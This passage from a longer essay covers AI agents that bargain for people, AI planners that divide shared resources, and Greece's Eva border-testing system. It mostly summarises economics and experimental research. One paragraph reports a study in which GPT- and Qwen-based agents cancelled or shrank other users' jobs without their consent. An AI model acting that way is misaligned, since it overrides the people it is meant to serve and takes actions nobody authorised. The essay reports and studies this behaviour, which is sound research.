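Forethought, a research organisation, sketched a narrower set of tools in 2026. In its design for automated negotiation, each party's agent deals through a trusted neutral system, which can use confidential information from both sides to find an agreement. In a companion design for arbitration, an AI adjudicator would collect the evidence, explain its decision and release money held in escrow. A dissatisfied party could pay for a human review. Krier relies on the courts as a last resort for unpaid fees, but cheap arbitration would matter most for deals too small to take to court.

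The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding infrastructure for this kind of bargaining. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) uses Krier's truck example and observes that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence of pollution. The programme concentrates on cryptography and secure hardware, which could let an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, or bind itself to a promise. ARIA has nearly £50 million for this work, including a test site, expected to open in early 2027, where agents will run small businesses in a working economy. ARIA largely leaves making agents faithful to their users to industry, and expects to make progress on secure coordination even with "misaligned" agents.

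In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and obscure prices. They consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

### Why honest bargaining can fail

Even when faster agents do the bargaining, each side still knows its own limit better than the other side does, and can gain by misstating it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller who each know what an object is worth to them but can only guess what it is worth to the other. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within them is possible, no bargaining rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless they rely on an outside subsidy or force somebody to take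 part at an expected loss.

The proof covers all possible bargaining rules. Any bargaining game can be replaced by a broker who asks both sides for their true values, works out how each would have played, and carries out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game. The proof therefore only has to consider brokers to whom both sides do best by telling the truth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no such broker can complete every worthwhile trade.

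Let one neighbour bargain with the smokehouse over a filter. The smokehouse's cost *c* and the neighbour's benefit *v* could each be anything from £0 to £1,000, with equal probability, and neither side knows the other's figure. Both name a price at the same moment. If the neighbour's offer is higher than the smokehouse's demand, they split the difference. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the prices are

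smokehouse's demand = ⅔*c* + £250

neighbour's offer = ⅔*v* + £83.

If the cost is £400 and the benefit is £600, the demand is £517 and the offer is £483, so the parties miss a deal worth £200. They agree only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least £250, so about 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so the parties lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains. No other rules would achieve a higher average gain in this example.

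A skilled AI advocate would shade its price in the same way, because that serves its user. The loss depends on the setting. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that two parties can trade efficiently under different assumptions about their preferences, and cites many proofs that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A truck with hundreds of possible routes may therefore get close to an efficient price. The smokehouse's neighbours cannot shop around, because one filter serves them all. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a similar impossibility result for public goods by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin.

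AI might also weaken the assumption that values are private. ARIA is interested in agents that can read each other's code and simulate each other's behaviour. An agent that could inspect its counterpart's instructions could detect the counterpart's bluffs. But people would have to let strangers' agents see their true limits, and anyone who wanted a better price could mislead their own agent.

### Free riding on a voluntary bargain

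Another problem remains even when everyone has complete information, because Coase's argument assumes that the affected people are already taking part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, add an earlier stage in which each person decides whether to take part. Only those who join then bargain, and they bargain perfectly.

Suppose the smokehouse has the right to emit smoke and will fit the filter at cost, for £590. The households that join buy the filter if it is worth at least £590 to them combined, and they split the bill equally. If they buy it, everyone breathes cleaner air, including the households that did not join.

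| Households that join | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £59 | £41 | – |
| 9 | £66 | £34 | £100 |
| 8 | £74 | £26 | £100 |
| 7 | £84 | £16 | £100 |
| 6 | £98 | £2 | £100 |
| 5 | No filter | £0 | £0 |

When all ten households join, any one of them can raise its gain from £41 to £100 by leaving, since the other nine will still buy the filter. Members have the same incentive to leave when there are nine, eight or seven of them, but not when there are six, because one more departure would end the deal. It is therefore stable for six households to pay and four to benefit without paying, and the filter gets fitted. But each of the six gains less than £2, so if joining takes £2 worth of time, no household will join.

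The ten households also have to settle who pays and who rides free, and each wants to ride free. If every household joins independently with the same probability, the only probability above zero that gives nobody a reason to change is about 3 percent. The chance that six or more then join is about one in ten million. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their model that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one.

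AI agents would make the arrangement with six payers possible again if they cut the cost of joining from £2 to a fraction of a penny. But a household would still save £59 by leaving a group of ten, even if bargaining were free, and an agent acting solely in its user's interest would recommend leaving.

Ellingsen and Paltseva give an example in which bargaining fails over a good that people can be kept from using. It answers defenders of the theorem who might object that clean air is a poor test because nobody can own it or exclude others from it. A high-quality electricity cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each of two families on an island. A low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together the families do best by sharing the cost of the high-quality cable, which leaves each with a gain of 8. But if one family refuses to invest, the other buys the low-quality cable alone and later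 sells access for 10. The family that refused gains 10 and the buyer gains 5. If both refuse, they get nothing. Refusing benefits a family only if it can credibly ignore all offers until the cable is in place. Software that binds an agent to its promises could also bind it to such a refusal.

People free ride less than Dixit and Olson's model predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested the model in a laboratory and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly when there were more players. Letting participants talk before they decided made little difference. Human decency may explain some of the difference between the prediction and the results. If so, an AI agent could make the result worse by bargaining harder than its user would.

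Krier's example of a coalition partly avoids the problem. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents uniting in a nanosecond to demand payment for accepting a factory's extra emissions. If only members share the money, people have a reason to join. But if the coalition pays the factory not to emit more, outsiders benefit without paying.

Krier says more about the opposite danger, that a resident will hold out for an absurd price. Homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the minimum they would accept and the software makes one offer for everyone. Krier thinks homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because inflating their minimum could kill the deal without raising their payment. That depends on how the club sets the price. If everyone is paid the highest minimum, the most reluctant homeowner can still gain by exaggerating. His other safeguards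 include taxing people on the value they claim and requiring those who veto a project to reimburse those who lose out. Neither is voluntary, because both have to apply to people who would prefer not to take part. Dixit and Olson likewise conclude that a form of coercion can restore efficiency.

### Richer people and their agents

One objection is that richer people could buy better agents. Krier expects the technology to become so cheap that the difference will be small, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, he proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one, as public defenders do for people accused of crimes. He also suggests vouchers modelled on Sweden's school system, or a basic allowance of computing for everyone. ARIA shares the worry about richer people having better agents and lists it as an unanswered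 question.

People with equally good agents would still have unequal bargaining power, because some have more money than others. Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute at a low price because he needs cash now. In Krier's truck example, if companies look for the lowest clean air fee, diesel fumes will likewise tend to go where residents most need the income, even if every resident has an excellent agent.

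Krier answers that the starting allocation of rights is a constitutional choice, which belongs to existing law and democratic politics. This concedes a lot, because citizens must settle whether residents own the clean air or companies own the right to use the road before the agents can trade, and such disputes over who pays often block collective action. He hopes that this kind of bargaining might one day help with disputes between states, but states have no court above them to enforce the contracts.

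### How delegates behaved in experiments

Before language models could negotiate, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, gave groups of six people ten rounds to collect 120 tokens. Each player began with 40 and could give 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group missed the target, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Groups whose members chose simple programs to play for them cooperated more and succeeded more often than groups that played for themselves. The researchers suggest that delegating worked as a commitment, because people could no longer give in to temptation halfway through. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs.

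Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas a language model may behave in ways its user did not choose. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a repeated public goods game in which they could sanction each other. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated poorly, while some conventional models kept contributing. People may also behave worse towards machines than towards other people. Karpus and colleagues, in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), found that participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but were less willing to cooperate with it.

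Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a single agent that served all the users. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five recent models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one such scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens, the units of text a model produces, from a budget of 100 million. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total:

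| Model | One shared agent | Separate agents that could message | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Many agents did nothing, and hard bargaining caused little of this shortfall. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. A group can therefore score well even when agents override the people they were supposed to bargain with.

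In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. A single agent shared by all the users honoured the request about twice as often as teams of agents did. In the teams, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the order or booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed before the message reached its working context. When a software check forced Opus 5 agents to read their messages before committing, 73 percent of previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without the check.

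With better rules, separate agents could outperform a shared one. In a clinic with a full calendar, separate Opus 5 agents at first found room for an urgent patient, and rebooked the patient they displaced, 71 percent of the time. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, they succeeded 95 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the shared agent, which did not have those instructions. Separate agents also did very well in a queue for software releases once they knew the manager's order of priority. But the agents were given these rules rather than negotiating them. Most people accept that urgent patients go first, but rival researchers may disagree about whose work matters most. The experimenters settled that question by assigning values to the jobs. The study also tested coordination mainly by message, so it does not show whether agents that could pay each other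 would do better.

Agents can fail for the opposite reason, because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent received a different number, the average number of jobs completed rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. These assigned numbers helped agents that saw the same evidence make different choices. A third model chose the same option in every condition.

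### Habermolt and consent through a delegate

Similarity is a larger problem when agents are supposed to represent different people's opinions. *Habermolt* describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf, extending the Habermas Machine so that people need not be present. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It then writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements, and can add one of its own. The site recalculates the winning statement whenever anything changes, and emails each user weekly to ask them to review an action that may have misrepresented them.

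By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The developers scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, and opinions that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing some of the users' views in what the agents wrote.

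Whether an AI agent's agreement counts as its user's depends on what the user authorised. Suppose a fisher tells her agent to rent out up to five days of her quota at £200 a day or more. If the agent accepts £220 a day, other crews can fairly hold her to the deal, because she agreed in advance to any bargain within those limits.

An agent that joins a discussion its user has never heard of has no such instruction, so it predicts what she would say. *Habermolt* cites earlier work in which Jarrett and colleagues judge a digital representative by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but correctly predicting that a user would consent does not give the agent her consent.

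The user's later silence does not fix this. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Treating their silence as agreement has the same weakness as Locke's tacit consent. The more the agent does, the harder it is for the user to check. Correcting the agent's memory changes only its future opinions, so the user has to find and fix each old one by hand.

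Habermolt can let people change their minds at any time because nothing yet depends on the result, but a spring closure of a fishing ground has to stay in force even if one crew regrets agreeing to it. The harder an agent's agreement is to withdraw, the clearer the agent's authority to make it needs to be. A standing limit on price and quantity may be enough for a small trade. If a closure would cost a crew its spring income, the agent should bring back a draft for the crew to accept, although someone will then have to spend time reading it.

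The consent of six households, even if properly authorised, cannot bind the four that stay out of the filter agreement. A rule that makes all ten pay may be the best solution, but it needs another source of authority, such as a vote in which all ten had a say.

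## AI planners that divide a shared resource

A rule that makes everyone contribute needs someone or something to apply it. Economists use the term "social planner" for a person, institution or program that decides how much of a shared resource each person receives. The planner can set these shares without persuading people to agree, and it can give less to those who put nothing back.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to divide a shared resource and tested it on groups of four people playing for money. Groups earned more under the AI than under three simple rules. The researchers then studied the AI's choices and wrote a one-line formula that did nearly as well and that players rated more highly than the AI. A community could adopt such a formula without giving an AI system any power over the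 resource.

### A field of 200 flowers

The players saw the shared pool as a field of flowers run by a "manager", which was either the AI or a fixed rule. The pool starts at 200 units and can never exceed that. In each round the manager offers every player a share. The player returns some of it to the pool and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever the players return grows by 40 percent, so

new pool = old pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned,

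up to the limit of 200. A pool that falls to zero never recovers. Most of the games lasted 40 rounds, but the players did not know the number, and the payment rule gave them little reason to plan for the end.

If the manager offers each player 50 units, the group can keep the pool full forever by returning 1/1.4 of what it receives, or about 71 percent. Each player then returns about 36 units and keeps 14, so the group earns 57 a round. If all four players keep everything, they share 200 units once and the game ends.

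A player still gains from free riding in the short run. If one player keeps all 50 units while the other three return 36 each, the pool regrows to 150, and an equal division gives everyone 37.5 in the next round instead of 50. The free rider gains 36 units and loses 12.5, while the other three lose 12.5 each.

Players could see what everyone received and returned, but they could not talk, vote or penalise each other. Koster and colleagues left those options out to learn what a planner could achieve where people cannot organise themselves.

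### Equal and proportional shares

The three simple rules all come from one formula. If *R* is the size of the pool and *c* is what a player returned in the previous round, the player's offer is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/(total returned by all four).

The first part is an equal share and the second is a share in proportion to the player's contribution. The number *w*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Take a pool of 200 and contributions of 20, 10, 10 and 0:

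| Rule | *w* | Gave 20 | Gave 10 | Gave 10 | Gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Proportional | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Under the mixed rule, for instance, the first player gets half of an equal share (25) plus half of a proportional share (50). This example assumes a full pool to keep the arithmetic simple. In the actual game, 40 returned units would regrow to only 56, and the mixed rule would offer the players 21, 14, 14 and 7.

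Both extremes have a weakness. The equal rule gives a free rider as much as anyone else. The proportional rule permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing even once, because a player with no flowers has none to return. It can also trap players who merely fall behind, since a smaller offer leaves them less to return, which reduces their next offer.

### Training on simulated people

Learning by trial and error takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers first built simulated players. They recorded 537 games between people under a range of rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network received nine numbers (the four current offers, the four contributions from the previous round and the size of the pool) and predicted how much one player would return.

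The researchers then trained the planner with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. The score was the total the four players kept over 40 rounds, which the paper calls the surplus. Equality did not count towards the score. The planner could remember earlier rounds and leave part of the pool unallocated.

Games between the simulated players closely matched the later games between people, including games under a rule that the networks had never encountered in training. This matters because results from a simulated economy are only as valid as its model of behaviour, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*.

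### What happened with human players

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played, with 40 groups under each rule. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in earnings. With four players it is 0 if all earn the same and 0.75 if one earns everything.

| Rule | Total surplus | Gini coefficient | Pools that lasted 40 rounds (%) | Games that ended with all four players active (%) |
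|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30 | 30 |
| Proportional | Highest of the simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60 | 0 |
| AI planner | About 150 percent above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65 | 36 or 55 |

The paper's wording makes the last figure uncertain. The paper reports all four players in 55 percent "of these" surviving games, or about 36 percent of all games. But 55 percent gives a whole number of games only as a share of all 40, so the correct figure may be 55 percent of all games.

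The equal rule's low Gini coefficient doesn't count in its favor, since most of its pools collapsed and left everyone with little. The AI's pools were hardly more likely to survive than the proportional rule's, but more people still had a share. Every proportional game that lasted had lost at least one player.

That also helps explain the gap in earnings. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the paper with more of the supporting analysis. It found that simulated players left alone with the pool returned more than it needed. Growth above 200 units is lost, so these players gave up earnings without benefiting the pool.

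To test whether players would learn to exploit the AI over time, the researchers had 80 new groups play three games in a row, half with a retrained planner and half under the proportional rule. They told the proportional groups that everyone could keep 29 percent of each offer indefinitely, and that taking more would benefit one player but shrink the pool if everyone did it. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the AI but fell under the proportional rule, despite this guidance.

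### Short exclusions and generous offers

When a player had returned nothing, the AI usually gave that player no flowers for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer. Similar strategies, which punish a betrayal briefly and then cooperate again, often do well in the prisoner's dilemma. The generous offer is important because a player who resumes cooperating cannot contribute much after receiving almost nothing.

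The AI's offers also depended on the size of the pool. When the pool was low, the AI gave most to the players who would replenish it, and when the pool was nearly full, the AI divided the flowers more equally. To check this, the researchers gave the AI false figures for the pool's size in simulated games. When they told it that the pool was a tenth of its real size, it divided the flowers much as the proportional rule would. When they exaggerated the size, its offers became more equal.

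Some of the AI's choices were harder to defend. The supplementary analysis by Koster and colleagues shows that it also excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. This may have raised the group's total, but the researchers describe the policy as hard to understand or explain. In a fishery, a crew that had kept to the rules could lose its quota for a season without anyone being able to explain why.

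### A formula that replaces the planner

The researchers therefore looked for a simple rule that behaved like the AI. They kept the formula for mixing equal and proportional shares, but let the balance depend on the size of the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)^22.

When the pool is full, *R*/200 and *w* are both 1, so everyone gets the same amount. At 180, *w* is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 0.10, and the rule is already close to proportional. The table shows the offers if one player gave half of the last round's total, two gave a quarter each and one gave nothing.

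| Pool | *w* | Gave half | Gave a quarter (each) | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 79.6 | 47.5 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 85.6 | 45 | 4.4 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 50 | 25 | Almost 0 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so an offer of less than one flower effectively excludes them. Under this formula, a player who has returned nothing stays excluded until the others have rebuilt the pool to about 169, and then receives a rapidly growing share, so nobody has to decide when to readmit a free rider.

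The researchers tried many exponents on simulated players and kept 22 because it produced the highest total earnings, so the choice puts total earnings ahead of other goals. With an exponent of 2, a free rider would receive about 6 units from a pool of 100 instead of nothing. A group that cared more about keeping everyone in the game could reasonably prefer another exponent, and could see from the formula what it was changing.

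### Why players preferred the formula

In a second experiment, the formula produced about the same group earnings as the AI, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the AI on 990 games and compared it with the formula again, using 80 groups for each. The formula again produced less inequality, but this time groups earned slightly more under the AI. Players still rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

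Each person rated only the manager they had played under, so the ratings don't reflect a direct choice between managers. The instructions also favoured the formula. Players under the formula read that the manager would share widely when there were many flowers and reward contributors when there were few, while players under the AI read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The higher ratings may therefore reflect the explanation, the more equal earnings or both. Which of these raised the ratings may matter little to a real community, since a simple rule comes with an explanation that a neural network lacks.

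Another experiment suggests that people do not object to algorithms as such. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. More than 60 percent chose the algorithm, and worry about human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants judged the decisions more favourably when a human had made them. They tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness if those decisions fitted a recognisable principle, but reacted badly to decisions that fitted none. An AI that sometimes excludes contributors seems likely to provoke the same bad reaction.

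Koster and colleagues conclude that AI can inform human policymakers instead of replacing them. In a fishery, the AI would then draft a rule that the fishers could read, change the exponent of, try for a season and drop. They could also keep using the rule after the company that built the AI withdrew its product. They would earn a little less than if the AI set the quotas each year, but any skipper could check the quotas with a calculator.

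The experiments did not test this, because the researchers imposed every rule. A better test would let players discuss the formula, amend it and vote on whether to use it. It would also allow a comparison with groups that can talk and choose their own fines, the conditions under which Ostrom's groups did best. The study compared the AI's rule only with other rules imposed on people who could not talk.

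### Winning votes in a game

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), gave the players a vote and trained a planner to be popular with them. It used the public goods game with four players and a pot that grows by a factor of 1.6, but one player began each round with 10 coins and the other three with 2 to 10. The planner decided how to divide the pot.

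The AI planner competed against three rules that the researchers named after political philosophies. Suppose the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and the three others each give both of their 2 coins. The pot grows from 11 to 17.6. The table shows how each rule would divide the pot, along with the AI's share of the vote against that rule across all the starting amounts.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI (%) |
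|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5 |

Participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted in a final paid stage. The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to people who contributed less than about half of their coins. It did not reliably win more votes than the liberal egalitarian rule when starting amounts were most unequal.

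The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who played under both kinds of referee, 62.4 percent voted for the AI. The human referees gave too little reward to poorer players who gave a large share of what they had. Voters did not know which referee was human, so the result does not show whether they would knowingly choose an AI.

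A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, did worse. When starting amounts were unequal, it paid the three poorer players at the richer one's expense. This favoured three of the four voters, but when real people played, those with more coins soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. When players chose between the two AIs, 57.2 percent voted for the one trained on human behaviour.

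Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the title "Democratic AI" in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They describe the project as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and draw on several theories to argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. For Joseph Schumpeter, voters choose leaders, who then have to govern and make strategic decisions. Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which groups press their interests. Deliberative democrats expect people to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Chantal Mouffe thinks politics always involves conflict and identity, and that some conflicts should stay unresolved.

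Part of the dispute is about the name "Democratic AI". Koster and colleagues had already written that their results did not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should remain in charge of implementing policies. They also acknowledged that a planner trained to win votes could neglect minorities. Sætra and colleagues accept that the research may be valuable, but worry that the public will take the label literally and that the label will ease the way for technocracy, or rule by experts. They add that if companies control the data and computing power, the result would be closer to oligarchy. Sætra later argued in Communications of the ACM that the Habermas Machine also dilutes democracy.

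The objection also applies to the method. In training, each simulated player's vote depended on how much that player had earned under each rule relative to their starting coins. This predicts votes in the game well, but it leaves no room for a richer player to hear the others' case and decide that the others deserve more. The human participants also could not propose a third rule or bargain over the two on offer. Their votes show that the AI's rule was acceptable to most people in their position, which is useful to know before a public debate, but they do not give the rule the authority it would gain by winning that debate. The 2025 planner has an even weaker claim to such authority because its players had no vote.

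### Many pools and many planners

Both studies gave four people one pool and one planner. Real commons overlap, so a farmer may share a well with some neighbours and a canal with others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated networks of 50 individuals, each at the centre of a small pool shared with their neighbours. Individuals tended to copy neighbours who were doing better, and anyone who ran too low on resources could not contribute.

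Of the simple rules, equal shares drove cooperation to almost nothing, while proportional shares kept it at about half but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In a network where a few individuals had many connections, a trained AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

In eight training runs without guidance, the AI never reached 90 percent cooperation. When it began by imitating simple rules, including one based on the 2025 formula, it succeeded in seven runs out of eight. It was less reliable on unfamiliar networks and over much longer periods, and its early gains faded on two of the four types of network.

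A simpler rule fitted to the AI's choices held up better on all four types. It sometimes let poorly connected individuals keep more of the pools centred on them. It divided resources mostly by contribution around moderately connected individuals, and more equally around the best-connected ones when resources were plentiful. As in the human experiments, a rule extracted from an AI proved more useful than the AI itself. But all the participants were simulated, and they followed a fixed formula that real users of a well or canal may not follow.

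Several planners could also conflict with each other. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, where 15 participants imagined an AI steward for every commons. In Shinto, *kami* are spirits that inhabit and care for places. Participants designed stewards for families, archives and community supplies, then looked for ways the stewards could go wrong.

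One problem was that people belong to several commons at once. A family's steward might want someone home for dinner while a neighbourhood's steward calls the same person to a meeting. The stewards might start bargaining over such conflicts, which people now settle themselves. Participants also noticed that a steward attentive enough to help people could watch them, and that deciding which needs are "basic" depends on local culture. Hu argues that a community should govern its own steward and that individuals must be able to leave, but recognises that whatever governs the steward needs governing too. Hu calls the work a provocation and not an empirical study, so it raises questions about AI planners but doesn't show how they would behave.

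### Who controls the pool and who sets the goal

The planner in the 2025 experiment already controls the resource. Players cannot take a flower that it has not offered them, so excluding someone takes no effort and always works. Koster and colleagues compare its offers to quotas, but a fishing quota works only if somebody stops the boats that exceed it. Most of the problems people want AI to solve remain unsolved partly because nobody has that control. A fishery could try to create it through monitoring and penalties, but states sharing the atmosphere have no planner above them. A planner is more plausible where one body already manages the supply, as with a reservoir, a research budget or a shared computing cluster.

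In the experiment, the planner also had exact data on what everyone returned, whereas a real planner often depends on what people report. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulated economy in which an AI set the taxes and the simulated workers learned to pay less by shifting income between years. Fishers might likewise land some of their catch elsewhere once they knew which figures determined their quotas.

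The researchers also chose the goal: they trained the 2025 planner to maximise total earnings, so a unit counted equally whoever received it. In simulations, adding a penalty for inequality made earnings more equal but reduced the total, and the size of the penalty determined the trade-off. Training can show a community the results of different penalties, but somebody still has to choose how to balance equality against total earnings. The pool also counted towards the score only through what players could take from it. Fishers who wanted part of the reef left alone would need a different score, and would have to persuade the others to accept it before training began.

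## Algorithms that allocated tests and vaccines in the pandemic

The researchers who ran the field of flowers chose the goal themselves and controlled every flower. People who had to ration tests and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic were rarely in that position. Greece wanted to find infected travellers at its borders, an aim most people could accept, but it had too few tests and did not know who was infected. Stanford's hospitals controlled their vaccine doses, but many of their doctors rejected the order in which the hospitals offered them. COVAX, the global programme for buying and sharing vaccines, had a formula for dividing doses among countries but could not get enough doses.

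### Choosing which travellers to test

In the summer of 2020, the Greek government and a team of researchers built Eva, a reinforcement learning system that chose which arriving travellers to test. The team published its results in *Nature* in 2021. An estimated 41,830 households arrived in Greece or passed through it every day, according to a university release on Medical Xpress (2021), and Greece tested about 17 percent of them, or roughly 7,100.

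Infected travellers without symptoms can't be identified by sight, so Eva used each traveller's country, region, age and gender, along with earlier test results, to decide whom to test. The University of Pennsylvania's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* explains that simply testing the groups with the most infections so far has a weakness, because the choice of whom to test also determines what data is available later. If Greece stopped testing travellers from a place that looked safe, it would not notice an outbreak there.

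Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot mach. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A common solution gives each option an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The table applies a simple version of that rule to three invented places of origin. Each score is the percentage of tests that came back positive plus 10/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tests so far.

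| Origin | Tests | Positive results | Positive (%) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | 400 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The next test goes to a traveller from B, although nobody from B has tested positive. Fifty negative tests are weak evidence, because if 3 percent of B's travellers were infected, there would still be a 22 percent chance of finding none among 50. After eight more negative results, B's score would fall below A's and testing would return to A. Eva's calculations were more elaborate, but according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), it also assigned tests to travellers about whom it had little data, to prevent blind spots.

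Allocating tests at the border was harder than choosing between slot machines. Infection rates change from week to week, unlike a slot machine's odds, so old results become less useful. Eva also had to choose tests in batches, before the results came back, whereas a gambler sees the result of each coin before playing the next. Under the rule in the table, a whole day's supply could go to travellers from B before anyone learned that they were healthy, so a system that works in batches needs to spread its tests across groups of travellers.

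*Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, describes Eva as both catching infected passengers and estimating how common the infection was. These goals conflict, because testing the riskiest people makes the infection look more common than it is. Suppose half of all arrivals belong to a group in which 2 percent are infected and half to a group in which 0.2 percent are. The true average is 1.1 percent, but if 90 percent of the tests go to the riskier group, about 1.8 percent of all tests will be positive. An analyst can correct for this by estimating each group separately, but only if the system keeps testing some low-risk travellers.

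Scimex reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on epidemiological metrics would have. Both figures rely on estimates of what the other policies would have found. The second comparison matters more, because a government without Eva would probably have used each country's case numbers instead of testing at random.

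The algorithm detected many more infections than random testing would have, but tests were so scarce that it still missed most of them. Assuming accurate tests, randomly testing 17 percent of households would catch about 17 percent of infections. Catching 1.85 times as many would raise that to about 31 percent, so more than two-thirds of infected travellers would still have entered the country.

Eva had more power than an adviser, since its choices determined who was tested. The case for letting it choose is still fairly strong, because the government had set the goal, each decision burdened a traveller little unless the result was positive, and test results regularly revealed the system's mistakes. One can still object that Eva selected people partly by age, gender and origin, and that many of them were visitors who had no vote in Greece. These objections would be much stronger if the same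 system had decided whom to turn away at the border.

Few governments went further. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, calls Eva's use across 40 Greek border points astoundingly impressive, but it found no case in which reinforcement learning alone had set a policy such as a lockdown or a restriction on movement. Such policies require trade-offs between health, income, schooling and freedom, and test results cannot show how much weight each should have.

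### Stanford's vaccine formula

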